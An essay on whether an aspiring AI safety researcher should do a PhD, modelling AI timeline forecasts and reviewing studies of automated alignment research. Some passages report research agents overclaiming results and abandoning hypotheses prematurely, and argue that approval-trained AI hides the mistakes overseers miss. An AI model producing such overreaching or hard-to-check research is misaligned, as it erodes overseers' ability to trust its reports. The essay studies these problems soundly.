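Someone who starts an American PhD in 2027 and becomes a professor can expect to have a research group in eight or nine years, and advanced AI may arrive first. Whether the wait makes sense depends on how likely the research is to matter by then and how much better the person will be at it. A simple calculation can combine the two, although people disagree widely about which numbers to use.

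### Counting the useful years

To estimate how many useful years a person can expect as a lead, you first choose the event after which their research would no longer help, and take a probability distribution for its date. For each year after they become a lead, you then find the chance that the event hasn't happened yet, and add these chances up.

Suppose the chance that the event still hasn't happened is 90% in the first year, then 75%, 60%, 45%, 30% and 15% in the next five, and zero after that. Someone who starts now can expect 0.90 + 0.75 + 0.60 + 0.45 + 0.30 + 0.15 = 3.15 useful years. Someone who spends the first three years training can expect 0.45 + 0.30 + 0.15 = 0.90 useful years as a lead. If research during training has no value, training first is the better choice only if a year as a lead is worth more than 3.5 times as much as a year of work without the training.

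How the wait compares with a forecast depends on which event is being forecast. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz lists several things people may mean by "timelines", including the time until an AI system has a particular capability, until AI has taken over AI research, until human decisions can no longer change the outcome, and until everyone is dead. For a safety researcher, the most relevant event is probably the point when human decisions can no longer change the outcome. But forecasters mostly predict capabilities, which are easier to define, so the researcher has to guess how long after a given capability their work could still make a difference. Their work could also stop mattering sooner, if AI does the research better than they can.

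Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, may follow a weak form of general AI within months or only after several years. In October 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, was a gap of 28 months. The middle half of the distribution ran from about eight months to almost ten years.

### What forecasters currently expect

The fastest prominent forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, a group that models AI progress. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) predicts that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development by much. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather have AI and no human researchers than the best human researchers in the world and no AI. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which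 could automate all white-collar work, will arrive before 2028.

Lifland and colleagues relied mainly on an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that AI progress at Anthropic is about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by a figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. Lifland's team extrapolated several trends from this and other data, with results ranging from February 2027 to mid-2028. They published quickly and say the modelling may contain errors, but they doubt that these would change the main conclusion. Zvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

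Metaculus asks about two milestones. According to The Decoder, the easier one requires a single "weakly general" AI system that can, among other things, solve the mathematics part of the SAT, an American university entrance test, from a picture and explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The harder one requires a system that reliably passes a two-hour Turing test in which the judges deliberately ask difficult questions, according to a copy of the criteria in *When will the first general AI system be devised*.

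The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a much slower forecast. The institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. It asked when most of the panel would agree that such a system exists.

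| Source and date | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably in 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028, presumably on the same condition |
| Metaculus, October 2026 | Weakly general AI | Median September 2027; middle half September 2026 to November 2029 |
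| Metaculus, October 2026 | First general AI | Median November 2030; middle half March 2028 to October 2036 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, April–May 2026 | AGI, as judged by most of the panel | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050, middle half 2039 to 2065 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, April–May 2026 | AGI, as judged by most of the panel | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |

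The experts' median of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. If we include the 20% chance that it doesn't, the probabilities are about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the overall median is closer to 2057. These figures are approximate because they come from multiplying the medians of two separate answers.

Some of the disagreement comes from the forecasts' different milestones. An AI system could automate AI research without being able to do every office job, and a panel may take a while to agree that AGI exists. But Top-Expert-Dominating AI must beat top experts at virtually all tasks, which is at least as demanding as the panel's AGI. The AI Futures Project puts the chance of it arriving before 2028 at 35–65%, while the experts put the chance of the panel's AGI arriving by 2039 at about 20%, a gap too large for definitions to explain. The survey took place six months before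 METR's estimate, but one report is unlikely to have moved the experts' median by twenty years.

Recent progress gives some reason to discount the slow forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. The survey itself contains an example. The experts' median forecast was that by the end of 2026, AI would have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take people up to 3.4 hours. METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed in May.

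However, Todd's comparison covers only 18 months of progress, and people whose forecasts for that period were too slow may still be right that the remaining obstacles will take decades. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in practice because their tasks must have answers that a computer can mark. Data from inside OpenAI and Google show that AI completes much shorter tasks in real work than on benchmarks. The length of task that AI could complete at OpenAI with 80% success also grew much more slowly from June to October than the fast forecasts implied.

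Naam uses hardly any data from Anthropic, because Anthropic hasn't published data as detailed as OpenAI's. The AI Futures Project last changed its mind largely because of METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic, so the two sides are partly looking at different companies. Comparable data on real research tasks from all three would help settle the matter, at least for the next year or two.

The fast forecasts also change quickly. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had shortened only slightly. Kokotajlo then gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029, and even under his model, the most aggressive in the group, the acceleration that METR's report implied for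 November had less than a 4% chance. Lifland's median then moved from about 2030 to 2027 in less than three months. Forecasts could be revised like this many times during a PhD, in either direction.

### A model with constant yearly risk

The waiting problem is easiest to solve if advanced AI has the same chance of arriving each year, given that it hasn't arrived yet. The half-life, h, is then the number of years it takes for the chance that it has arrived to reach 50%. Half-lives of 3, 5 and 10 years mean yearly chances of about 21%, 13% and 7%.

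Under constant risk with a half-life of h years, the chance that AI hasn't arrived after L years is 2^(−L/h). For example, with a half-life of 5 years, it is 50% after 5 years and 25% after 10. Someone who becomes a lead today can expect K useful years, where K is about 1.44 × h. Someone who becomes a lead in year L can also expect K useful years from then on if AI hasn't arrived, so their expectation as of today is K × 2^(−L/h).

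If work as a lead is worth m times as much per year as starting now, the two plans break even when m × K × 2^(−L/h) = K. This gives

m = 2^(L/h).

This formula treats the years of training as worthless, which is wrong for a PhD student who works on safety. Suppose research during training is worth half as much per year as direct work. The K useful years divide into K/m after the person becomes a lead and K × (1 − 1/m) before. If each year as a lead is worth x, the plans now break even when

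½ × (1 − 1/m) + x/m = 1.

Multiplying by m gives ½ × (m − 1) + x = m, so x = (m + 1)/2. The table shows m, with the lower requirement x in brackets.

| Wait before leading | Half-life 3 years | Half-life 5 years | Half-life 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.6 (1.3) | 1.3 (1.2) | 1.1 (1.1) |
| 5 years | 3.2 (2.1) | 2.0 (1.5) | 1.4 (1.2) |
| 8.5 years | 7.1 (4.1) | 3.2 (2.1) | 1.8 (1.4) |

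It takes roughly two years to go from a new PhD to a faculty post, or to a lead post in a company if things go well. The published estimate for learning to lead is five years, and the middle of the range for the whole American academic route is 8.5 years.

For someone who already has a PhD, two more years of preparation need to improve their work by only 10–60% to be worthwhile, even if the person produces nothing useful in that time. The half-life matters much more for someone choosing whether to start a PhD. If it is 10 years, a doctorate spent on safety research needs to make only a modest difference, but if it is 3 years, someone on the full academic route would have to become about four times as productive.

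### "In ten years" and "within ten years"

The researcher who gave the five-year estimate argued that a PhD looks unattractive if transformative AI is likely within five years, but much better if it is likely within ten, because about five years would remain for work as a lead. A reader objected that this treats "within ten years" as if it meant "in ten years". Because transformative AI could also arrive next year, the reader thought people should generally start research as soon as possible.

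Another reader replied that research doesn't have to be useful in every possible future. He thought it plausible that a PhD makes someone's research three times as good, because a few researchers produce a large share of the value. If so, it may be better to do that improved research for half as long. He also pointed out that the average arrival time of advanced AI is later than the half-life, and that its arrival doesn't mean that everyone dies.

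The objection is right about what the words mean, but how much it affects the decision depends on which distribution the speaker has in mind. The results below are for a five-year wait, assuming that research during training has no value.

| What the speaker believes | Useful years if starting now | Useful years as a lead | Required multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI arrives in exactly ten years | 10 | 5 | 2.0 |
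| AI arrives within ten years, with all dates equally likely | 5 | 1.25 | 4.0 |
| AI has a half-life of ten years | 14.4 | 10.2 | 1.4 |

The half-life version requires a smaller improvement than the exact date. Although AI might arrive next year, it also has a 50% chance of arriving after the ten years, perhaps long after, and those later years favour training. Someone who is sure that AI will arrive within the decade can't count on those years, and needs twice the improvement that the exact date requires.

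More generally, uncertainty about when advanced AI will arrive doesn't favour starting at once if the average arrival date stays the same. Someone who trains for five years has no useful years as a lead if AI arrives during training, and has more the later it arrives after that. Spreading out the possible dates can therefore raise the expected number of useful years but not lower it. But it also raises the chance of having none, which may matter to someone who cares about their own career as well as the total.

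A threefold improvement would justify the wait in the first and third cases, but not in the second. However, a PhD may not improve a given person's work that much. The claim that a few researchers produce much of the value describes differences between people, and those differences might come from talent or luck rather than from a doctorate.

The same reader who defended the PhD added that people worried about existential risk should generally do one only if it contributes directly to alignment. Another commenter thought the original argument overstated the downside of a PhD, since a student can do safety research throughout. The lower figures in brackets in the earlier table allow for this, though half is only a guess at what the research is worth.

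### Testing the assumptions

In the model, someone who starts direct work now never gets better at it, which makes waiting look better than it is. Suppose the half-life and the wait are both five years, and the direct worker's output doubles after five years. A doctoral student whose research is worth half as much during training then needs to reach 2.5 times the direct worker's starting level to break even, instead of 1.5 times. That is 25% above the direct worker's level by then, so the PhD has to add 25% beyond what experience alone would have taught. Such improvement on the direct route does happen. Hubinger, who had no doctorate, got his own team about four and a half years after entering the field.

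If the person retires in 40 years, work after an 8.5-year wait would need to be 1.9 times as valuable, rather than 1.8, at a half-life of ten years. At a half-life of three years, the requirement doesn't noticeably change. Even if advanced AI never came, 8.5 years of unproductive training would use up about a fifth of the career, so later work would need to be 1.3 times as valuable to make up for it.

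Whether research loses all its value when AI arrives matters more. Suppose it keeps 5% of its value for the rest of the 40 years, perhaps because people still have to check AI systems' work. With a half-life of three years and a wait of five, the required multiple falls from 3.2 to 2.0. If research keeps 10% of its value, the multiple falls to 1.7. These small shares have a large effect because far more of the 40 years come after AI arrives than before. Someone who expects a long and difficult transition should include this remaining value, but someone who expects an irreversible catastrophe should not.

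The assumption of constant risk is doubtful. Suppose AI can't arrive for the next four years, and after that the chance that it still hasn't arrived halves every year. The median arrival is five years away, the same as if that chance halved every five years from the start. But a five-year wait would now have to multiply your yearly output by 7.5 to break even, instead of 2.0, because nearly all the useful years come before the training ends. The median alone is therefore little help in deciding whether to wait.

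In Metaculus's forecast for the first general AI, the yearly risk instead falls over time. The forecast's quartiles imply a risk of about 18% a year until March 2028, 14% from then until November 2030, and 11% from then until October 2036. A falling risk makes sense even if you expect steady progress, because if general AI hasn't arrived by 2032, the people who thought it would be hard were probably right. The AI Futures Project gives another reason, that growth in computing power and in the number of human researchers will slow.

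The next table shows the total useful years under three of the forecasts, if each milestone ends useful work and research during training is worthless. The figures for Top-Expert-Dominating AI are based on a 50% chance, the middle of the AI Futures Project's range, and a constant risk, which implies a half-life of about 1.1 years. The Metaculus figures keep the yearly risk at 11% after 2036. The survey figures use straight lines between the published dates and a 40-year career.

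| Forecast | 2-year wait | 5-year wait | 8.5-year wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI, 50% before 2028 | 3.4 | 21 | 176 |
| Metaculus, first general AI | 1.3 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

The figure of 176 shouldn't be taken literally. If advanced AI hasn't arrived by 2030, the fast forecast was presumably wrong, and the forecasters would no longer expect a 50% risk every 14 months. But the first row shows that no plausible gain in skill justifies a five-year wait if the fast forecast is right and research loses its value once advanced AI arrives. Under the other two forecasts, a good PhD could well be worth the wait.

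Someone who thinks the fast forecast and the experts' forecast are equally likely to be right should average the useful years under each, rather than the multiples. This gives requirements of 1.1, 1.3 and 1.5, which are close to the experts' figures because nearly all the useful years come from the experts' slower forecast. Someone who starts now can expect about 27 useful years under that forecast and fewer than two under the fast one.

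This result assumes that a year's work is equally valuable in both futures, which people dispute. If AI comes soon, few researchers will have worked on the problem, so each one's work may matter more. Useful work is also easier to identify when the systems are much like today's. If a year's work in the fast future is worth ten times as much, the requirement rises from 1.3 to 1.9 for a five-year wait, and from 1.5 to 2.3 for an 8.5-year wait.

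Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* gives reasons to doubt such a large factor. If AI research becomes fully automated soon, governments will probably not have invested much in safety or signed binding agreements. Safety organisations may have plenty of money but not enough time to spend most of it, and researchers will have little time to use AI systems for safety research before superintelligence arrives. These conditions limit what one additional researcher can achieve.

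A year of safety research may also be worth more at some times than at others. Some people argue that researchers working shortly before AGI will know much more about how it works, so effort should shift towards that period. *“Endgame safety” for AGI* calls this a bad argument and doubts that the final stage will leave enough time. The size of the field matters too. A reader of *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines* wrote that being one of 300 researchers seems more useful than being one of 1,500. This is a good reason for a contributor to start early, but a weaker one for a lead, because a field with 1,500 researchers, many of them junior, has more people who need someone to direct their work.

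### Personal fit and the case for acting early

In January 2023 an adviser at 80,000 Hours, giving a personal view, argued that the decision to do a PhD depends less on AI timelines than people think. How well a PhD suits the person can affect its value more than the median forecast does. Supervisors differ in how much they direct and support students, groups differ in how closely people work together, and some students do badly on long, solitary projects.

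The adviser supported this with a Metaculus forecast whose median was July 2027. Forecasters gave a 9% chance that the milestone had already been reached and a 41% chance that it would come after January 2029, six years after the calculation. A six-year delay would therefore preserve 45% of the value (41/91), even if all work became useless once the milestone was reached. The delay would be worthwhile if it slightly more than doubled the person's impact.

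This method gives the same answer as adding up the useful years only if the risk is constant. The forecast also included an 11% chance that advanced AI would arrive after 2050. If we draw a smooth curve through the adviser's figures and add up the years to 2050, the required multiple falls from 2.2 to about 1.8. The adviser thought even the published distribution was too narrow, because nobody can predict such things reliably, and that a wider one would make planning around a single date even less sensible.

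The adviser also argued that a PhD is more than a delay. Students produce research, and after the first year or two of an American programme the work resembles a junior research job. Some careers practically require the degree, so skipping it leads to a different career rather than to the same job six years earlier. But the adviser conceded that if advanced AI comes soon, it will probably come from scaling up current methods, which are harder to study at a university than in a company. It makes sense for prospective students to check whether they can get the job they want without a PhD before starting one.

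A critic agreed about medians and personal fit but thought that the conclusion didn't follow. The critic argued that because estimates had become shorter, fewer people should be doing PhDs, and someone considering one should need a better fit than before. The adviser replied that the argument combined the claim that plausible changes in timelines have a fairly small effect on the value of a PhD with the claim that fit has a large one. The critic rejected the first. In the model, the adviser and the critic can both be right, over different ranges of half-life. For a five-year wait, shortening the half-life from ten years to five raises the requirement from 1.4 to 2.0, and fit could easily matter more than that. Shortening it from five years to about one raises the requirement from 2 to 21.

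There are reasons to act early besides the predicted date of advanced AI. Some people in the field think newcomers overestimate how much experience they need, because a few made useful contributions within their first year, though most of those had a background in machine learning or AI. Others argue that people who choose a PhD tend to underestimate what they could do if advanced AI came soon, including work outside research, such as policy or public communication. They also note that forecasts have repeatedly moved closer, so plans should allow for that happening again.

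On the other side, *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines* warns about people who come to believe in short timelines and immediately drop everything for projects that could produce results quickly. Many of them have too little research experience to help much if AGI does arrive soon. The post suggests writing down how likely you think it is that AGI arrives in 2027, 2032 and 2042, making the best plan for each date, and estimating how much each plan would reduce the chance of catastrophe. The next step is to multiply each estimate by the probability of its date and choose the plan with the highest result ("argmax" is the mathematical term for this).

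The exercise is useful, but it tests each plan only against the future it was made for. In the following invented example, the three dates have probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%.

| Plan | Value if 2027 | Value if 2032 | Value if 2042 | Post's method | Average over all dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start direct work now | 2 | 4 | 6 | 30% × 2 = 0.6 | 4.0 |
| Train for two years, then work | 0 | 5 | 8 | 40% × 5 = 2.0 | 4.4 |
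| Do a PhD, then lead | 0 | 1 | 12 | 30% × 12 = 3.6 | 4.0 |

The post's method favours the PhD by a wide margin. Averaging over all the dates makes the three plans nearly equal, with two years of training slightly ahead, because it also counts what each plan achieves when its assumed date is wrong. The table leaves out the value of being able to change plans. Someone can work on what would help by 2027, see whether AGI has arrived, and then decide what to do for the next five years.

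The median date has barely changed since the adviser wrote, but most of the time before it has passed. The adviser probably used Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, which had a median of October 2027 in a copy from February 2025 and September 2027 in October 2026. The median was four and a half years away in January 2023 and is now less than a year away. The upper quartile is November 2029, so a six-year delay would now leave at most a third of the value and require at least a threefold improvement to make up for the loss.

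Weakly general AI was always a doubtful choice for the event that ends useful research. Forecasters in October gave about a 25% chance that it already existed, yet safety researchers evidently still have plenty to do. The forecast for the harder milestone has moved slightly later. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) had a median of April 2030 in the February 2025 copy and November 2030 in October 2026. Adding up the useful years before this milestone gives a requirement of about 2.1 for a six-year delay, which is similar to the adviser's figure from 2023.

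The adviser's argument therefore still holds for someone who accepts the Metaculus forecast for general AI, or a slower one. For someone who accepts the AI Futures Project's forecast, a good fit can't make up for contributing nothing for five years. Zvi considers a plan bad if it relies on having time after 2027, or if it assumes everything will happen in 2027 and has no fallback. A doctorate partly avoids both problems if the student does safety research from the first year, under an advisor who already works on it. If it begins with two years of courses and unrelated projects, it avoids only the second.

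## Whether human research leaders will still be needed on arrival

The calculations in the previous section mostly assumed that a research lead's work keeps its full value until advanced AI arrives and then loses all of it. The change may be more gradual. AI systems could take over parts of a lead's job years earlier, or they could make leads more valuable for a while by carrying out far more of their ideas. A lead chooses questions, judges results and trains people, and AI systems have progressed more on some of these tasks than on others.

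### Choosing questions

The best evidence that AI can choose its own research directions comes from an Anthropic paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). AI agents running on the company's model Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs (sycophancy) and obeying disguised harmful requests (jailbreaks). Five agents worked on each behaviour in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour and received a score. It could then see what the other agents had tried and propose a better method.

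The score measured how far a method closed the gap between the model's original performance and a perfect one. For example, a method that raises a model from 40% to 70% on a test closes (70 − 40)/(100 − 40), or half, of the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the scores from three to five tests with a geometric mean, so a method earned nothing unless it improved every test. They disqualified methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities and didn't let agents copy answers from a stronger model.

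For all ten behaviours, the agents' top method also improved results on a test they had never seen. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. In an early trial closer to real development, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an unfinished version of the stronger Opus 4.8. This brought the model's score in behavioural audits to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full training. The audits covered only the ten behaviours.

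Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers for ideas on seven of the ten behaviours. These researchers had worked in technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each spent up to eight hours on an idea. On all seven behaviours, the agents' best method overtook the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. Running five agents for that long cost about $128, at roughly $4 an hour per agent, excluding the hardware for training. Each human idea cost up to $1,200 in pay.

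Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the agents could revise their ideas after seeing the scores and the human researchers couldn't. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 methods, which overstates their performance because some high scores are luck. On three of the seven behaviours, no human idea both improved the score and passed the check on general abilities. A researcher who had seen that result might have fixed the problem with a small change.

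A second experiment is more relevant to leadership. In 30 runs, the agents started from a human idea and had to give it a fair try before moving on. In another 30, they chose their own direction. Both sets did about equally well, so having a person choose the starting point brought no measurable benefit. However, all the agents had read the same survey of human research, and they stayed close to it. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods built on a single published approach.

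People had also made the earlier and more important choices of which behaviours to correct and which tests to use. The choice of tests mattered a lot, because agents that worked to improve their score on only one test found methods that didn't generalise. A failure that nobody has noticed has no test, so these agents couldn't work on it. The study shows that AI can choose among methods once somebody has defined success, but not that it can decide which failures deserve attention.

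### Judging results

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions that came without a score to improve. These were the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect a change in the character of the data given to a model that makes predictions from tables.

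For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, rented processors, full access to the web and $3,000 to spend on model use. The original authors then graded its paper as they would a conference submission. They gave the paper on personas 2 out of 6, a reject, and the other 1 out of 6, a strong reject.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments, although nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors. The original authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

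When results were disappointing, the agents dropped good hypotheses after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other rejected six approaches within fourteen hours, with about 110 hours left, and wrote a paper concluding that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

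The agents could also ask AI reviewers for criticism. Their main reviewer never accepted a draft. It raised many of the objections that the human graders later made, but mixed them with a long list of minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started again, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. The agents were bad at deciding how to respond to results, which is a central part of a lead's job.

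Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the submissions. The agents also had to produce a paper, so they couldn't simply report that they had failed. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon start improving itself uncontrollably, which could have influenced the design. But when they repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software, most of the same problems appeared. They plan to test newer models, including Anthropic's Opus 5 and Fable 5.

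Both studies used Opus 4.8, so their results probably differ more because of the tasks than because of the model. Chen's agents received a score after every attempt and could keep the best of many, while Kirgis's agents had to interpret their results themselves.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that safety research depends unusually heavily on this kind of judgement. A company can measure a model's capabilities directly, but it can't safely release a possibly dangerous model to find out whether it causes serious harm. Researchers therefore have to judge the risk from honesty tests, experiments on weaker models and other indirect evidence.

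They also have to combine that evidence. Suppose three tests each miss a dangerous model 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three miss it 0.1% of the time. If they share the same blind spot, all three miss it 10% of the time. Wrongly assuming independence would therefore understate the risk a hundredfold, even if the 10% figure for each test is accurate.

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute expect AI to make mistakes in research harder to catch. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that people notice and leaves the ones they miss. Agents trained the same way are also likely to make the same mistakes. As AI takes over more of the research, Bowkis and colleagues expect people to act more like a funding body, deciding which directions to support and whether to believe the results.

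The same argument also casts doubt on that role for experienced leads, because human judgement on these tasks is systematically flawed too, and future safety methods may rest on arguments that no person can follow. The field may badly need good judgement when human leads can no longer provide it.

### Training people

There is much less evidence on whether AI can train researchers. Neither study tried to turn a beginner into a research lead, which would take years. The AI reviews in Kirgis's study hint at what to expect. A student could get such criticism every day, more often than most advisors can offer it. But if the reviews give a fatal flaw and a clumsy sentence similar weight, the student learns little about what matters, and teaching that is much of what a good mentor does.

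In *On the Value of Doing a PhD in the Age of AI*, Phillip Isola (2026), who runs an AI research group at MIT, expects that becoming an expert will take almost as many hours as it did before AI, because the human brain limits how fast people learn. If he is right, an organisation that wants expert human judges in the early 2030s has to begin training them now.

Contributors develop judgement by running experiments, but they may also lose many of those opportunities because agents now do much of that work cheaply. A group that hires fewer contributors saves money but produces fewer future leads.

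However, junior researchers can now practise giving directions much earlier. In *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days*, Sohl-Dickstein (2025) told an audience of researchers that language models and graduate students need surprisingly similar things from whoever directs them, above all a clearly defined task at the right level of detail. But managing agents doesn't fully prepare junior researchers to lead people, because a good student objects to a bad plan, while language models often fail to question the premise of a request, as Kirgis and colleagues point out.

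### What the AI companies expect

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks AI may not need much originality to take over AI research. In *Automating AI Research*, he wrote in May 2026 that there was at least a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. He accepted that AI can't yet invent radical new ideas. But he argued that the field mostly advances when people scale up a working system, see what breaks and fix it, and that AI is already good at many parts of that process.

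Clark's evidence that AI can do original work is modest. Mathematicians tried a Google model on around 700 problems posed by Paul Erdős and got 13 solutions, one of which they considered mildly interesting. He also wrote that it isn't yet clear how much of AI research, as opposed to engineering, AI can automate.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern" by that month. It defines the intern as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities, so the intern contributes to research without leading it. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

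OpenAI's next target, which it may miss, is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Most people who finish a PhD in mid-2027 and want a faculty job would not have started one by then.

If Bowkis and colleagues are right, Clark's argument applies better to making AI more capable than to making it safe. Fixing whatever breaks works well when you can see that something has broken. Chen and colleagues share this concern and expect that some failures will appear only when agents work for days at a time, so each fix will be slow to test, while capabilities continue to improve with faster feedback. There could therefore be a period, of unknown length, in which AI does most capability research but safety research still needs human leads.

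### Three views of the doctorate

Sohl-Dickstein, an Anthropic researcher known for originating diffusion models, which many image generators use, says a conversation with a graduate student prompted his talk. The student expected AGI in about three years, but a little later described a plan to finish the PhD in a couple of years, do a postdoc and then look for a faculty post. Sohl-Dickstein thought the student believed the forecast in conversation but ignored it when making plans.

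He gave the talk again at Stanford in June 2026. According to Huxiu's abridged Chinese transcript, *Anthropic科学家：如果AGI三年内到来，读博士还有意义吗？* (2026), he argued that people accept a less exciting conventional career because it is safe, but that it no longer offers that safety if AI is about to change society on a large scale. He also warned that someone could spend two years on a result that a later model produces from a single prompt.

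His predictions have held up fairly well. In August 2025 he thought AI would probably solve open mathematical problems within about six months, and it began solving some of Erdős's problems around that November. By June 2026, the length of software tasks that AI could complete had grown faster than he had expected.

But the student's plan was more consistent with the forecast than Sohl-Dickstein suggests. The student would finish the PhD before the three years were up, and only the later steps depended on what happened afterwards. If three years was the student's median estimate, there was an even chance that AGI would take longer and those steps would still make sense. Planning a postdoc also does no harm until you give something up for it, for instance by choosing a safe, publishable topic over an urgent one. Sohl-Dickstein's argument is a good reason not to make such sacrifices, but a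 weaker reason to leave a PhD for a company job, which advanced AI could disrupt just as much.

Isola, writing for students who are just starting, responds to the worry that nobody can plan five years ahead in such a fast-moving field. He argues that a doctoral student's job is to look for the edge of what people know, so the student can move when the edge does. He adds that forecasts may be wrong by a factor of ten, and that people will still want humans who deeply understand each part of a problem, perhaps especially if AI becomes smarter than they are.

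Isola's point about the slow pace of human learning can also support the opposite conclusion. If it takes a person a fixed number of years to become an expert and AI keeps improving, AI may overtake the student before the training ends. Understanding a subject deeply doesn't let you improve on a system that understands it better. Isola believes the human role in research will persist, but he doesn't explain what would stop AI from taking it over. His case is stronger in safety, where somebody has to decide whether to trust the system and can't rely only on what it reports about itself.

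*In an AI era, PhDs will be more important than ever* (Chu, 2026) argues that the commonly proposed "human in the loop", a person who checks what an AI system does, is useless without enough expertise to follow the research. In Chu's view, a society that stopped training PhDs would lose the ability to correct AI's mistakes and to decide where research should go. He therefore expects governments, companies and the public to highly value trustworthy experts who can keep up with AI and direct it.

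Society may need such people without anyone paying for them. A company racing its competitors may prefer to skip a slow human check, and a few experts might be enough to do it. Chu himself cites research finding that AI-written reviews of papers are better than the best human ones, which makes it less obvious that people will be the better judges. A reputation for sound judgement also takes years to earn, so the first people to benefit would be those who already have one. Chu makes a good case for a government to keep funding doctorates, but he gives a student much less reason to expect a senior role after completing one.

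Sohl-Dickstein also expects skilled people to become more valuable at first. In 2025 he predicted that the very best would be in extreme demand "before demand drops to almost nothing". At Stanford he described a period in which one person directing a team of agents could do several years' work in a week, followed by another in which people no longer add much. Isola and Chu expect the human role to last, so much of the disagreement is about how long people will be able to contribute.

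### Substitute or complement

AI substitutes for a research lead if it can do the lead's job, and complements the lead if it makes their work more valuable, as cheap labour makes a good plan more valuable. A helpful measure of a lead's value is how many more useful results a group gets with the lead than without.

In an invented example, five human contributors run 50 experiments a year. Having a lead raises the share of experiments that produce something useful from 10% to 30%, because without one, most test the wrong thing or nobody interprets them correctly. The table shows what happens when agents increase the number of experiments to 500.

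| Who runs the experiments | Experiments a year | Useful without a lead | Useful with a lead | Added by the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human contributors | 50 | 5 (10%) | 15 (30%) | 10 |
| Agents with poor judgement | 500 | 50 (10%) | 150 (30%) | 100 |
| Agents with nearly the lead's judgement | 500 | 140 (28%) | 150 (30%) | 10 |
| Agents with the lead's judgement | 500 | 150 (30%) | 150 (30%) | 0 |

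Cheap AI agents with poor judgement make a human research lead ten times as valuable. As the agents' judgement improves, the lead's contribution falls to zero, even though the group still produces as much. The same kind of AI can therefore complement a research lead at first and replace them later.

The tenfold increase assumes one lead can keep track of 500 experiments. If the lead has time to improve only 100 of them, the lead adds 20 useful results, twice the original figure. Time could well be the limit, since Kirgis and colleagues note that grading an agent's work in depth takes an expert days.

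The order of the two phases affects how long it makes sense to wait. Suppose a lead adds 10 useful results a year in 2027 and 2028, 100 a year in 2029 and 2030, and none after that. Someone who leads from the start of 2027 adds 220 results. Someone who spends two more years preparing adds 200, which is only 9% less. If the yearly number were constant until the same end date, the two-year wait would halve the total. Someone who needs four more years adds nothing in either case. A period in which AI mainly helps leads is therefore good for people who are nearly ready, but does nothing for those who become leads after it ends.

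### How to tell which is happening

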